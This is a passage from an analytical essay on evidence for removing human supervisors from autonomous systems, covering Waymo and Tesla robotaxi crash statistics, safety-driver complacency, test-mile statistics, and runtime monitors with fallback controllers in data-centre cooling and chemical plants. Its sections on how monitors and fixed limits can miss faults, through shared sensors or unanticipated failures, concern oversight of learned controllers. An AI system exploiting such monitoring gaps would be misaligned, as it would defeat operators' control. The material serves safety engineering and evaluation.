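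A better driving policy makes the operator's job harder because it leaves less to do. Waymo's operators prevented one contact every 226,000 miles, which at an average of 30 mph is about 7,500 hours of driving, or nearly four years of full-time work. Operators must be ready to act within a second or two, even though they may need to do so only once in four years. If the policy became ten times better, most operators would never need to prevent a contact in their careers.

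In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. People noticed 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability was constant. The difference disappeared when monitoring the gauges was their only task, which is a good argument for giving safety drivers no other tasks.

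A supervisor who is watching the road can still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour. Then the car in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the lane. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 still hit the object while looking at it. They seem to have expected the car to avoid it. Trained operators may do better, but an eye-tracking camera can't detect this kind of failure.

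A driver's fading attention can cancel out an improvement in the policy. Suppose a policy fails dangerously 10 times in 100,000 miles and the driver catches 95% of the failures, so an average of 0.5 get through. The next version fails only 5 times, but the driver has come to trust it and catches 80%, so an average of 1 gets through. A gate based on the supervised crash rate would reject the better version. People who supervise software agents can have a similar problem when they approve actions without reading them.

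### Tesla's robotaxis before and after the monitors left

Tesla's robotaxis are a more recent test, because the company has run them with and without supervisors. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars. Tesla moved the supervisor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’*. A person there can't reach the brake pedal, so they probably catch fewer sudden failures than a safety driver would.

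Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 reported crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Outside estimates suggest they had driven about 800,000 miles by January, which would mean about one crash every 57,000 miles.

Tesla started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. In July, its head of AI said that the cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The newest count is in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla that uses the company's reports to federal regulators. By the end of September, the cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without monitors and had 24 reported crashes, or one every 83,000 miles.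 Cars with monitors had had 19 reported crashes in total.

From these figures, the cars appear to have crashed less often without a monitor than with one, but the two periods are hard to compare. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that by July the company was running unsupervised cars in six cities in Texas and Florida. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* says they often ran only in outlying areas. The software had probably changed too.

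Mileage with supervisors is also hard to determine. By July, customers had travelled about 2.1 million paid miles with a supervisor on board, but this includes the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla uses safety drivers and the supervised version of its software. The 19 crashes may not include those in the Bay Area, so dividing them by the total mileage could make the monitored cars look safer than they are.

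#### Did the driverless cars get worse?

Motorhead describes a surge in driverless crashes. There were 3 a month from May to July, then 9 in August and 6 in September. But mileage grew even faster, so the crash rate per mile fell if Tesla counted all the miles in the same way. The cars had 6 to 9 crashes in their first 380,000 miles (one every 42,000 to 63,000 miles), depending on how many of July's crashes came before Tesla announced that mileage. They then had 15 to 18 crashes in roughly 1.6 million miles (one every 89,000 to 107,000 miles). With so few crashes, the improvement could be partly luck.

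Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" is also hard to interpret, because the company could decide what counts as notable. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, found only two reports for the month to mid-July, and in both a human driver had hit a stationary Tesla. But Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, reported that a remote operator drove one of the cars into a tree stump in Houston in May.

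#### When the supervisor causes the crash

The Houston crash is one of five in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since Tesla began removing the monitors. In Dallas, a car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. When the remote operator moved it forward, it touched the SUV at 0.4 mph. In Austin in July 2025, an operator drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, after the onboard monitor could not get it to move.

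Crash reports leave out remote takeovers that go well, so Lambert's point that every takeover in the reports ended in a collision would hold however good the operators were. The five cases still reveal a weakness in the policy, because in four of them the car had stopped or could not continue before the person took control. They also show that a supervisor can cause crashes as well as prevent them. In one of Uber's earlier crashes, the safety driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

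People can help a stuck car without driving it remotely. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox include none in which a remote operator was driving, according to Motorhead.

In September, Tesla began commercial rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). By mid-November, the Cybercab had eight reported crashes, four in driverless cars and four in versions with controls and a human supervisor (Loynds, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, 2026). We can't tell whether the supervisors made a difference without knowing how many miles each version drove.

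The crash reports also leave out every collision that a monitor prevented. Electrek calls that number unknown, and without it nobody outside Tesla can estimate c. If the monitors prevented half of the collisions, the early cars would have crashed about once every 29,000 miles without them, or once every 6,000 miles if the monitors prevented 90%.

### Why comparisons with human drivers are uneven

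Comparing these cars' crash rates with those of human drivers can be misleading, because minor crashes are counted more fully for the cars. The federal data include the Dallas car's contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph, which a human driver probably wouldn't have reported to the police. Schwall and colleagues cite a federal estimate that people never report 60% of crashes that damage only property. Correcting for this means multiplying the police-reported human rate for these crashes by 2.5, which still leaves out contacts that cause no damage. A fleet with twice the police-reported rate could therefore be safer than human drivers.

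Comparing only serious crashes helps, because people are less likely to hide or ignore them, but both datasets still need to define those crashes the same way. Waymo's count of three actual airbag crashes includes any in which either vehicle's airbags went off. The Waymo's own airbags went off in only one, so comparing all three with human data that counts only a driver's own airbags would overstate Waymo's count by a factor of three.

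A fair comparison with human drivers also requires similar roads and weather. Waymo's Phoenix cars stayed on roads with limits of 45 mph or less and did not drive without an operator in heavy rain or dust storms. Researchers can get a fairer baseline from naturalistic driving studies, which put cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars to record even minor collisions. Waymo found that its collision rates compared well with those in these studies, but Schwall and colleagues warn that such comparisons are very hard to do properly.

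A supervised car's safety record comes from a machine and a person working together, so even if a fair comparison favours the car, it does not show that the machine alone is safer than a human driver.

### What better rules for safety drivers can fix

People who favour supervised testing can reply that the Tempe crash shows the need for better supervision. SAE J3018, voluntary guidance from the engineers' association SAE International, covers how to train safety drivers and safely test prototype automated vehicles on public roads. Waymo's practice in Phoenix shows what careful supervision can involve. The company chose operators with good driving records, trained them on defensive driving and fatigue, restricted their phone use and continually monitored them for drowsiness.

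Written rules achieve little if nobody enforces them. The first version of J3018 appeared in 2015, three years before the Tempe crash. Uber's own procedures told drivers to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. A camera was filming the driver as she looked down. The NTSB criticised Uber for ineffective oversight of its drivers.

Real-time driver monitoring might have saved Herzberg. If an alarm had sounded once the driver had looked down for two seconds, the car would have been about four seconds and roughly 75 metres from the impact. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked at 7 m/s² would have needed about 59 metres to stop, provided she saw Herzberg as soon as she looked up.

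Better supervision by itself makes the supervised record a worse guide to driverless performance. Suppose training raises the share of failures that drivers catch from 80% to 95%. The training is well worth doing, because only a quarter as many failures get through. But the developer must now multiply the supervised collision rate by 20 instead of 5 to estimate the driverless rate, and a small error in the catch rate changes that estimate more. If the drivers actually catch 97%, the correct multiplier is about 33.

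A developer therefore needs to simulate the outcome of every takeover, as Waymo did, and to know how often the drivers miss something. Engineers could measure this on a closed course by making the car fail without warning, such as by ignoring a dummy in the road, and counting how often the driver doesn't step in. This would probably underestimate how often drivers miss something on public roads, because a driver on a test track expects something to go wrong.

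## How much clean operation justifies removing the supervisor

Before removing the safety driver, a developer needs to know how often the car would seriously hurt someone on its own. Serious crashes are so rare that a small test fleet could easily drive for a year without one, even if its software were several times as dangerous as a human driver. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), made this the best-known objection to relying on test miles.

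Carmakers approve driver-assistance systems by driving them long distances, but this takes too long and costs too much for systems that take over more of the driving. The engineers Wachenfeld and Winner call this problem an "approval trap", as Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021) note in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*.

### The rule of three

Suppose serious crashes happen independently of each other, at an average rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is

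exp(−λn)

To be 95% confident that a car's rate is below λ, the developer needs a distance that a car with rate λ would complete without a serious crash only 5% of the time:

exp(−λn) = 0.05

λn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

n ≈ 3 ÷ λ

Under the rule of three, a system that completes n miles without a failure has a failure rate below 3/n, with 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to deaths on American roads, which occurred at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with the same confidence, that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

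A car needs fewer clean miles to be tested against human drivers on less severe crashes, because those crashes are more common. Waymo publishes benchmark rates for human drivers on the kinds of streets where its robotaxis operate. Per million miles, these drivers have 0.21 crashes that seriously injure or kill someone and 3.77 that injure anyone. By the rule of three, a car would need about 14.3 million clean miles for the first rate and 0.8 million for the second. The test takes more miles where the roads are safer. In Phoenix, where the serious-injury rate is 0.10, a car would need 30 million clean miles, compared with 7.7 million in San Francisco, where the rate is 0.39.

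A single serious crash ends the test, even if another driver caused it. A developer could decide in advance to allow one such crash, but would then need about 22.6 million miles instead of 14.3 million. It can't decide this after the crash because, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, extending a failed test gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck.

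A car exactly as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of completing the required distance without a serious crash, and it would have to be 4.3 times as safe to have an even chance. Small improvements are even harder to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet of 100 cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to detect a death rate 20% below the human one. Measuring a death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, so the test would cause much of the harm it was meant to prevent.

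### What a clean 50,000-mile phase can show

Using Waymo's benchmark rates, we can calculate how often different drivers would complete California's 50,000-mile driverless phase without a crash.

| Driver | No serious-injury crash | No injury crash of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as the average human | 99% | 83% |
| Ten times as dangerous | 90% | 15% |

A record without serious crashes is therefore almost no evidence that the car is as safe as a human driver. Even a car 100 times as dangerous would pass about a third of the time. Counting all injury crashes works much better, but the phase would still pass 15% of the cars that are ten times as dangerous as human drivers and fail 17% of those that match them.

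The supervised phase can still expose common faults, such as blocking junctions or stopping for no reason, but it can't establish a low rate of serious harm, so the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.

### Whether minor events predict serious ones

Counting events that happen more often, known as leading indicators, is one way to get more evidence from the same miles. Injury crashes are 18 times as common as serious-injury crashes in Waymo's human benchmarks, and near misses are even more common.

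In extreme value analysis, as Betschinske and colleagues describe it, engineers measure how close a car comes to a collision, fit a curve to the closest cases, and extend the curve to estimate how often the car would collide. Åsljung and colleagues tried this on ordinary human driving and got results consistent with traffic statistics, using far fewer miles than counting crashes would need. But the estimate depended heavily on which measure of closeness they chose.

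The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. That is reasonable for a policy that usually brakes in time and occasionally brakes a little late. But the assumption could fail badly for a policy that never detects pedestrians in reflective clothing, because the distance it keeps from other pedestrians would not reveal that fault.

Waymo's driverless record allows a rough test of whether minor crashes predict serious ones. By June 2026, its cars had been in about 183 injury crashes. If one in 18 had been serious, as in the human benchmarks, there would have been about 10 serious crashes, but there were about 3. The human ratio overestimated the number of serious crashes for Waymo, but it could underestimate the number for a different system.

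The types of crash help explain why the ratio doesn't carry over. Of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 were rear-end collisions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied federal crash reports from several companies. In rear-end crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal.

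A count of minor crashes therefore largely measures how other drivers behave around the car. Only 7 of Waymo's injury crashes were pedestrian crashes. If a software fault had doubled that number, the total would have risen by just 4%. Leading indicators are more informative when engineers choose a separate one for each kind of serious crash. For pedestrian crashes, the indicator could be late braking for pedestrians.

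### Counting scenarios instead of miles

Most test miles are uneventful, so many engineers prefer to test the car in specific scenarios. They estimate how often each scenario occurs on the road and how often the car crashes in it, then add up the results:

crash rate = sum over all scenarios of (encounters per mile × chance of a crash per encounter)

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles, and the car hits the child in one of every 1,000 simulated encounters. This scenario adds 0.01 crashes per million miles, so a fleet would have to drive an average of 100 million miles to have one such crash.

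Steimle and colleagues cite a calculation by Amersbach in which one set of examples produced 10³¹ possible test cases. Amersbach's method for reducing them still left 120 million. A thousand computers, each running one case per second, could finish those in about 33 hours, so the reduced set is manageable if the simulator is accurate enough.

It is harder to know whether the list is complete, because a missing scenario adds nothing to the sum. Suppose the listed scenarios give a rate of 0.05 serious crashes per million miles, but an unlisted one occurs once every million miles and causes a serious crash in a fifth of cases. The true rate is then 0.25, five times the estimate and slightly worse than the human benchmark. A 50,000-mile road test would have only a 5% chance of including the missing scenario.

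Betschinske and colleagues found no published threshold for how complete a set of scenarios must be. They also point out that a car can pass two similar test cases and still behave differently in a case between them.

Waymo has tested its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These scenarios are useful because people died in the real crashes. But human drivers caused all of those crashes, so the tests can't include a crash that only a machine would cause.

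### Combining evidence in a safety case

In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers can get around the approval trap by measuring how often individual components fail and using those rates to calculate how often the whole system will fail. The paper describes the methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

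In their simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. After allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate the chances of a miss at about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is roughly

(0.001 × 0.002) + (0.001 × 0.003) + (0.002 × 0.003) = 0.000011

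The estimate is about 1 in 90,000. Engineers who tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 successful stops, 100 times as much data, to reach the same estimate.

This reduction depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. Suppose that something like heavy spray blinds two sensors at once in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. The system would then fail about ten times as often as the calculation predicts, but the 1,000 recorded encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case. Their full framework has a separate step for failures that sensors share, and the safety argument depends on that step finding them.

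The wider argument for combining evidence is that developers already know something about a car before they start testing it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem asks how much driving adds to the confidence a developer already has. This is more realistic, but the answer depends heavily on that earlier confidence.

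For example, suppose a developer believes there is a 90% chance that its car has 0.05 serious crashes per million miles and a 10% chance that it has 2.1, ten times the human rate. We can update the 10% after different distances without a serious crash:

| Clean miles | Chance that the car is ten times as dangerous as a human |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 50,000 | 9.1% |
| 1 million | 1.4% |
| 2 million | 0.2% |

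The 50,000-mile phase barely changes the developer's belief, so nearly all the confidence at that point comes from earlier evidence. A regulator who started at 50% would still be at about 47% after the same phase. Betschinske and colleagues warn that engineers have no standard way to turn expert judgement or experience with older systems into a starting probability, and recommend starting from a neutral position until one exists. Starting there gives up most of the saving in miles.

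A safety case can therefore justify releasing a car with far fewer than 14.3 million clean miles, but only if reviewers can examine the reasons for the developer's initial confidence.

### Enlarging exposure in small steps

Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain whatever methods developers used, so they suggested pilot studies before widespread use and regulations designed to change as evidence arrives. They did not conclude that driverless cars should stay off the roads.

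Removing the supervisor in small steps limits the harm if the developer is wrong about the car's safety. A car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would cause an average of 0.1 serious crashes in 50,000 miles but 21 in 10 million.

The rule of three also helps the developer choose the size of each step. After m clean miles, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of serious crashes is below 3 ÷ m per mile. At that upper limit, doubling the total mileage would bring an average of three serious crashes, however long the clean record already is. Increasing the mileage by a tenth would bring an average of 0.3.

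*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco grew from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. Clean miles alone could not have justified a nearly 200-fold increase in two years, so the decision to expand depended on other evidence, including Waymo's experience in Phoenix.

### Why a software update partly resets the count

The rule of three assumes that the crash rate stays the same throughout the test. A software update can change that rate, and Betschinske and colleagues note that even small changes to a system can significantly alter its behaviour.

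Miles driven by an earlier version still show how often children run into the road or other drivers jump red lights, and engineers can replay recorded situations to the new version. Betschinske and colleagues accept that validated replay can replace a new road test after each software change during development. But they would still require full road testing after a sensor change, because a new camera or even a new mounting position can affect what the car detects. Replay also has the weaknesses of any open-loop test.

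A small developer may never drive the required miles on any single version of its software. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, needs 143 days to cover 14.3 million miles. If the developer releases an update every six weeks, the fleet will drive only about 4.2 million miles on each version.

Waymo now drives enough to test new versions much faster. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025. The total reached 271.3 million by June 2026, an increase of roughly 3.5 to 4 million miles a week. At that rate, the whole fleet could cover 14.3 million miles in about four weeks. But the public would share the road with the new version during those weeks, so a canary release and good earlier tests still matter.

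Waymo combines the miles from all its releases in its published comparison, arguing that splitting them would weaken the statistics and that recent miles make up most of the total. This average can hide a bad update. Suppose a fleet has 0.01 serious crashes per million miles for 250 million miles, and then an update makes it as dangerous as human drivers for the next 20 million. The combined rate would still be 88% below the human benchmark.

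### What Waymo's driverless record shows

Waymo calls driving with no human driver in the car "rider-only", although many of the trips have no rider either. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. These are approximate counts, based on Waymo's published reductions:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
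|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

With only three serious crashes, chance noticeably affects the figure. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, but even the low end is a large improvement.

#### How Waymo made the comparison

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and uses police reports to identify serious injuries. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and includes injuries to people outside its cars. For the human-driver benchmark, it uses police records and mileage from the same areas, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

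The comparison also has to count vehicles the same way on both sides. The average police-reported crash in the United States involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of human crashes by total vehicle miles would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as counting each vehicle involved would.

Waymo raises the benchmark for all injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't apply this correction to the serious-injury benchmark, so the 95% figure doesn't depend on it.

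#### Limits of the record

The figures cover only surface streets, in cities with little snow. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to judge its effect on deaths. Quartz reported in July 2026 that critics also cite the small number of severe crashes and how much of the data comes from Waymo or its research partners. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison shows an improvement over average driving in these areas but does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

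Empty cars may explain some of the reduction in injuries. Jang found that nobody was on board in 52% of driverless crashes. Among crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

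Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell as much as injury crashes did. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the improvement, although they could still make the injury figures look somewhat better.

#### What other researchers found

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS instead read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, most of them very minor, and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. They calculated that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo still supplied the mileage, because no federal rule requires companies to report it.

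IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) used 64 crashes in about 50 million miles and reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers. The overall reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures probably differ partly because they cover different crashes over different periods. The benchmarks may also contribute, since IIHS used the whole urban area while Waymo gave more weight to the parts of the city where it drives.

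Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on judging crash reports. Waymo cites a study of 25 million driverless miles in which property-damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and bodily-injury claims were 92% lower. Against drivers of newer cars only, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo did this research with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it is not fully independent, but the results are consistent with IIHS's conclusion that the improvement is large.

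### Whether the gates predicted the outcome

Waymo's record is strong evidence that it was right to remove its drivers, but that evidence came years after the decision. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to find a statistically significant reduction in serious-injury crashes, using 56.7 million miles driven by January 2025.

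Waymo says this kind of evidence helps to validate the process it uses to approve releases. It does, but a poor process can also approve a safe system. Suppose half of all candidate systems are safe. If a process approved systems at random, 50% of those it released would be safe, compared with perhaps 95% for a very good process. One safe release is therefore less than twice as likely under the very good process as under the random one. Waymo has approved many versions, which adds evidence, but the versions share much of their design and the published results combine them.

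A better test would compare the outcome with a forecast made before release. Waymo has not published the acceptance criteria it used, but its 2020 study of supervised driving in Phoenix provides something close to a forecast. The study's two actual and five simulated airbag crashes imply that, without operators, the cars would have had about 1.15 such crashes per million miles, not much better than the 1.32 in Waymo's current benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix.

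The driverless cars in Phoenix have since had 0.30 crashes per million miles, about a quarter of the rate that the study implied. Seven crashes are too few for a precise forecast, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The simulations may have overestimated the crash rate, the software may have improved, or the growth of the service area may have contributed. The published data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

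Waymo could run a clearer test by publishing a predicted injury-crash rate before each major update and then reporting that version's results separately. At its current mileage and crash rate, the fleet has about ten injury crashes a month, so a month or two of data would be enough to show whether a forecast was several times too low.

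## Industrial plants: from advice to direct control within fixed limits

Developers of driverless cars need so many miles without incident partly because little else can prevent a crash if the policy fails with no driver in the car. Engineers who run cooling systems and chemical plants can confine a learned policy to narrow limits and keep an older, well-understood controller ready to take over. Some engineers think this makes much of the evidence from simulation, shadow mode and supervised trials unnecessary. Others reply that limits protect only against faults that somebody anticipated, so the stages are still needed to find the others.

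### How a fallback controller works

The usual design, the Simplex architecture, combines an advanced controller, which may be a learned policy, with a simpler one that engineers have verified. A monitor switches to the simpler controller when the plant gets too close to a limit. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), this keeps the plant properly controlled even if the advanced controller has bugs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the fallback more modestly, as a complement to testing and verification.

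Another advantage, according to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, is that engineers don't need to verify the monitor and the backup again when they change the advanced controller. A software update would then weaken the safety evidence much less than it does for a driverless car. But Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the advanced controller, even with a backup.

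The monitor has to switch to the older controller before the plant reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which hasn't hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. Suppose a server room with a limit of 25°C is warming by 0.3°C a minute and will keep warming at that rate for three minutes after the older controller takes over. The monitor must switch by 24.1°C. If it checks only every five minutes, the room could warm by another 1.5°C between checks, so it must switch by 22.6°C. That leaves the policy a much narrower temperature range in which to save energy.

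### Google's data centres

#### Advice in 2016

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that recommended settings for pumps, chillers and other cooling equipment. Engineers at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks on past sensor data to predict how efficiently a building would use energy. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would keep the plant within its limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

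The system cut the energy used for cooling by 40% when the engineers tested it in a live data centre by switching it on and off. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that this figure later drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

Advisory mode falls between shadow mode and supervised operation. The system's recommendations affect the plant only if a person acts on them. Operators can reject advice that fails to account for something the sensors don't measure, such as a pump due for repair. Google's operators also learned from the system, for example that it was better to spread the cooling load across more equipment.

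During the advisory stage, operators also said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. The later system made a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. If an operator needed two minutes to check and enter each one, the work would take 9.6 hours a day.

Like shadow mode, the advisory stage can't show what would have happened if operators had accepted the recommendations they declined. It also reveals little about the effect of frequent small changes, because the results of an operator making four changes in an eight-hour shift don't show what 96 would do. Each change might be harmless on its own, but together they might make a pump speed up and slow down all day.

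#### Direct control in 2018

By August 2018, the system was controlling the cooling in several data centres directly, as Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Operators still supervised it, and they had far more time to step in than a safety driver does. The system repeated four steps every five minutes:

1. Software in the cloud took a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
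2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software eliminated actions it had low confidence in, and chose the one that would use the least energy within the operators' safety limits.
4. The data centre's local control system checked the instructions against its own limits and carried them out.

Google used eight safety mechanisms, which fall into three groups:

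| When they apply | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Before an action | Estimates of uncertainty; checks in the cloud and then locally |
| While the policy is in control | Continuous monitoring for broken limits; constant communication between the cloud and the plant |
| When the policy loses control | Automatic switch to a neutral state; smooth transfer; conventional rules as a backup; human override |

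The local check can stop a bad instruction even if the cloud software is faulty. But if both checks use the same wrong sensor reading, both can approve a bad action. *GURU* (2026) reports that in nuclear plants the main concern about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. Gamble and Gao describe two separate sets of limits, but do not say how far the two checks relied on the same sensors.

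When direct control began, the plants used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than in the past. Nine months later, in mid-2018, the improvement had reached about 30%. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to the growing amount of training data. Because they compared the plants' performance with the same plants' past performance, other changes at the sites could explain part of the improvement. Google had restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, giving up some savings for safety.

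### Two buildings where the limits were hard to write

Google and DeepMind later tested a similar policy with the building-management company Trane, at a university and in a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) report the results in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. The policy and Trane's existing controller alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and demand, which is a much better test than a comparison with past years. The policy used 9% less energy than Trane's controller at the university and 13% less at the complex.

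The researchers had no accurate simulator of either plant, so they relied heavily on limits and a fallback. The existing controller ran each plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the policy could take over. Control returned automatically to the existing controller if the policy broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or could not find a permitted action.

Engineers and building managers wrote 59 limits on the policy's actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. The software could guarantee that actions stayed within their limits, such as a maximum temperature setting, but could only predict whether the readings would stay within theirs. The policy met those 24 limits most of the time, about as reliably as the existing controller.

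To allow for errors in the predictions, the researchers trained ten networks and measured how much they disagreed. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average prediction for an action is 44.2°F. If the standard deviation of the networks' predictions is 0.5°F, the software adds it to the average, gets 44.7°F and permits the action. If the standard deviation is 1°F, the total is 45.2°F and the software rejects the action.

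This method can fail when all the networks learn the same mistake. Trane's controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings had hardly varied in the old records. Networks trained on those records predicted energy use well, but their predictions often did not depend on the settings at all. If this were true of every network, they would agree about the effect of changing a setting, and there would be no disagreement to reveal the mistake.

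The researchers found the problem by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as cooling experts expected. They eventually trained the networks only on data from periods when the policy was in control, although there was about ten times as much data from the old controller. The fallback made it safer to collect the policy's data, but it could not have revealed why the predictions were wrong.

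The building managers could easily recognise a violation but struggled to list every limit in advance. Some limits conflicted and left no permitted action. Others stopped the policy from doing things that the old controller did routinely, so the engineers relaxed them. The "fixed" limits changed during the trial. Engineers need to check a relaxed limit as carefully as a new version of the policy.

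Enforcing a limit also depends on accurate sensors. In one case, the supply water had to stay at or below 45°F, but the policy set a chiller to 47°F. The chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, so the supply sensor still showed 45°F. The policy had learned to correct for the mismatch and stayed within the limit as written. If the error had been in the supply sensor, the water would have been too warm and the monitor would have shown no violation.

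### A chemical plant, a gas plant and a busy data centre

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, describes a fuller sequence at a chemical plant owned by JSR. The policy had to control a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Conventional automation could not handle this part of the plant, so experienced operators had been adjusting the valves manually.

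Engineers trained the policy in a simulator built from the plant's design information. They checked it against past data, including how it would have responded when problems occurred. Then they ran it on live data, and veteran operators judged whether its instructions were satisfactory. Finally, it controlled the column for 35 days in January and February 2022. The plant's existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, stayed in place. The products met their specifications, and operators basically only had to monitor the process.

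The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year in total. The plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system used 40% less steam than manual control and coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. The same policy kept working after the plant was modified.

Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several learned controllers were running the process that removes acidic gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineers again trained the controllers in a simulator, kept the plant's safety functions and extended the controllers' role in three phases. In early results, the process used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. These results come from the companies involved, and a detailed evaluation was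 still under way.

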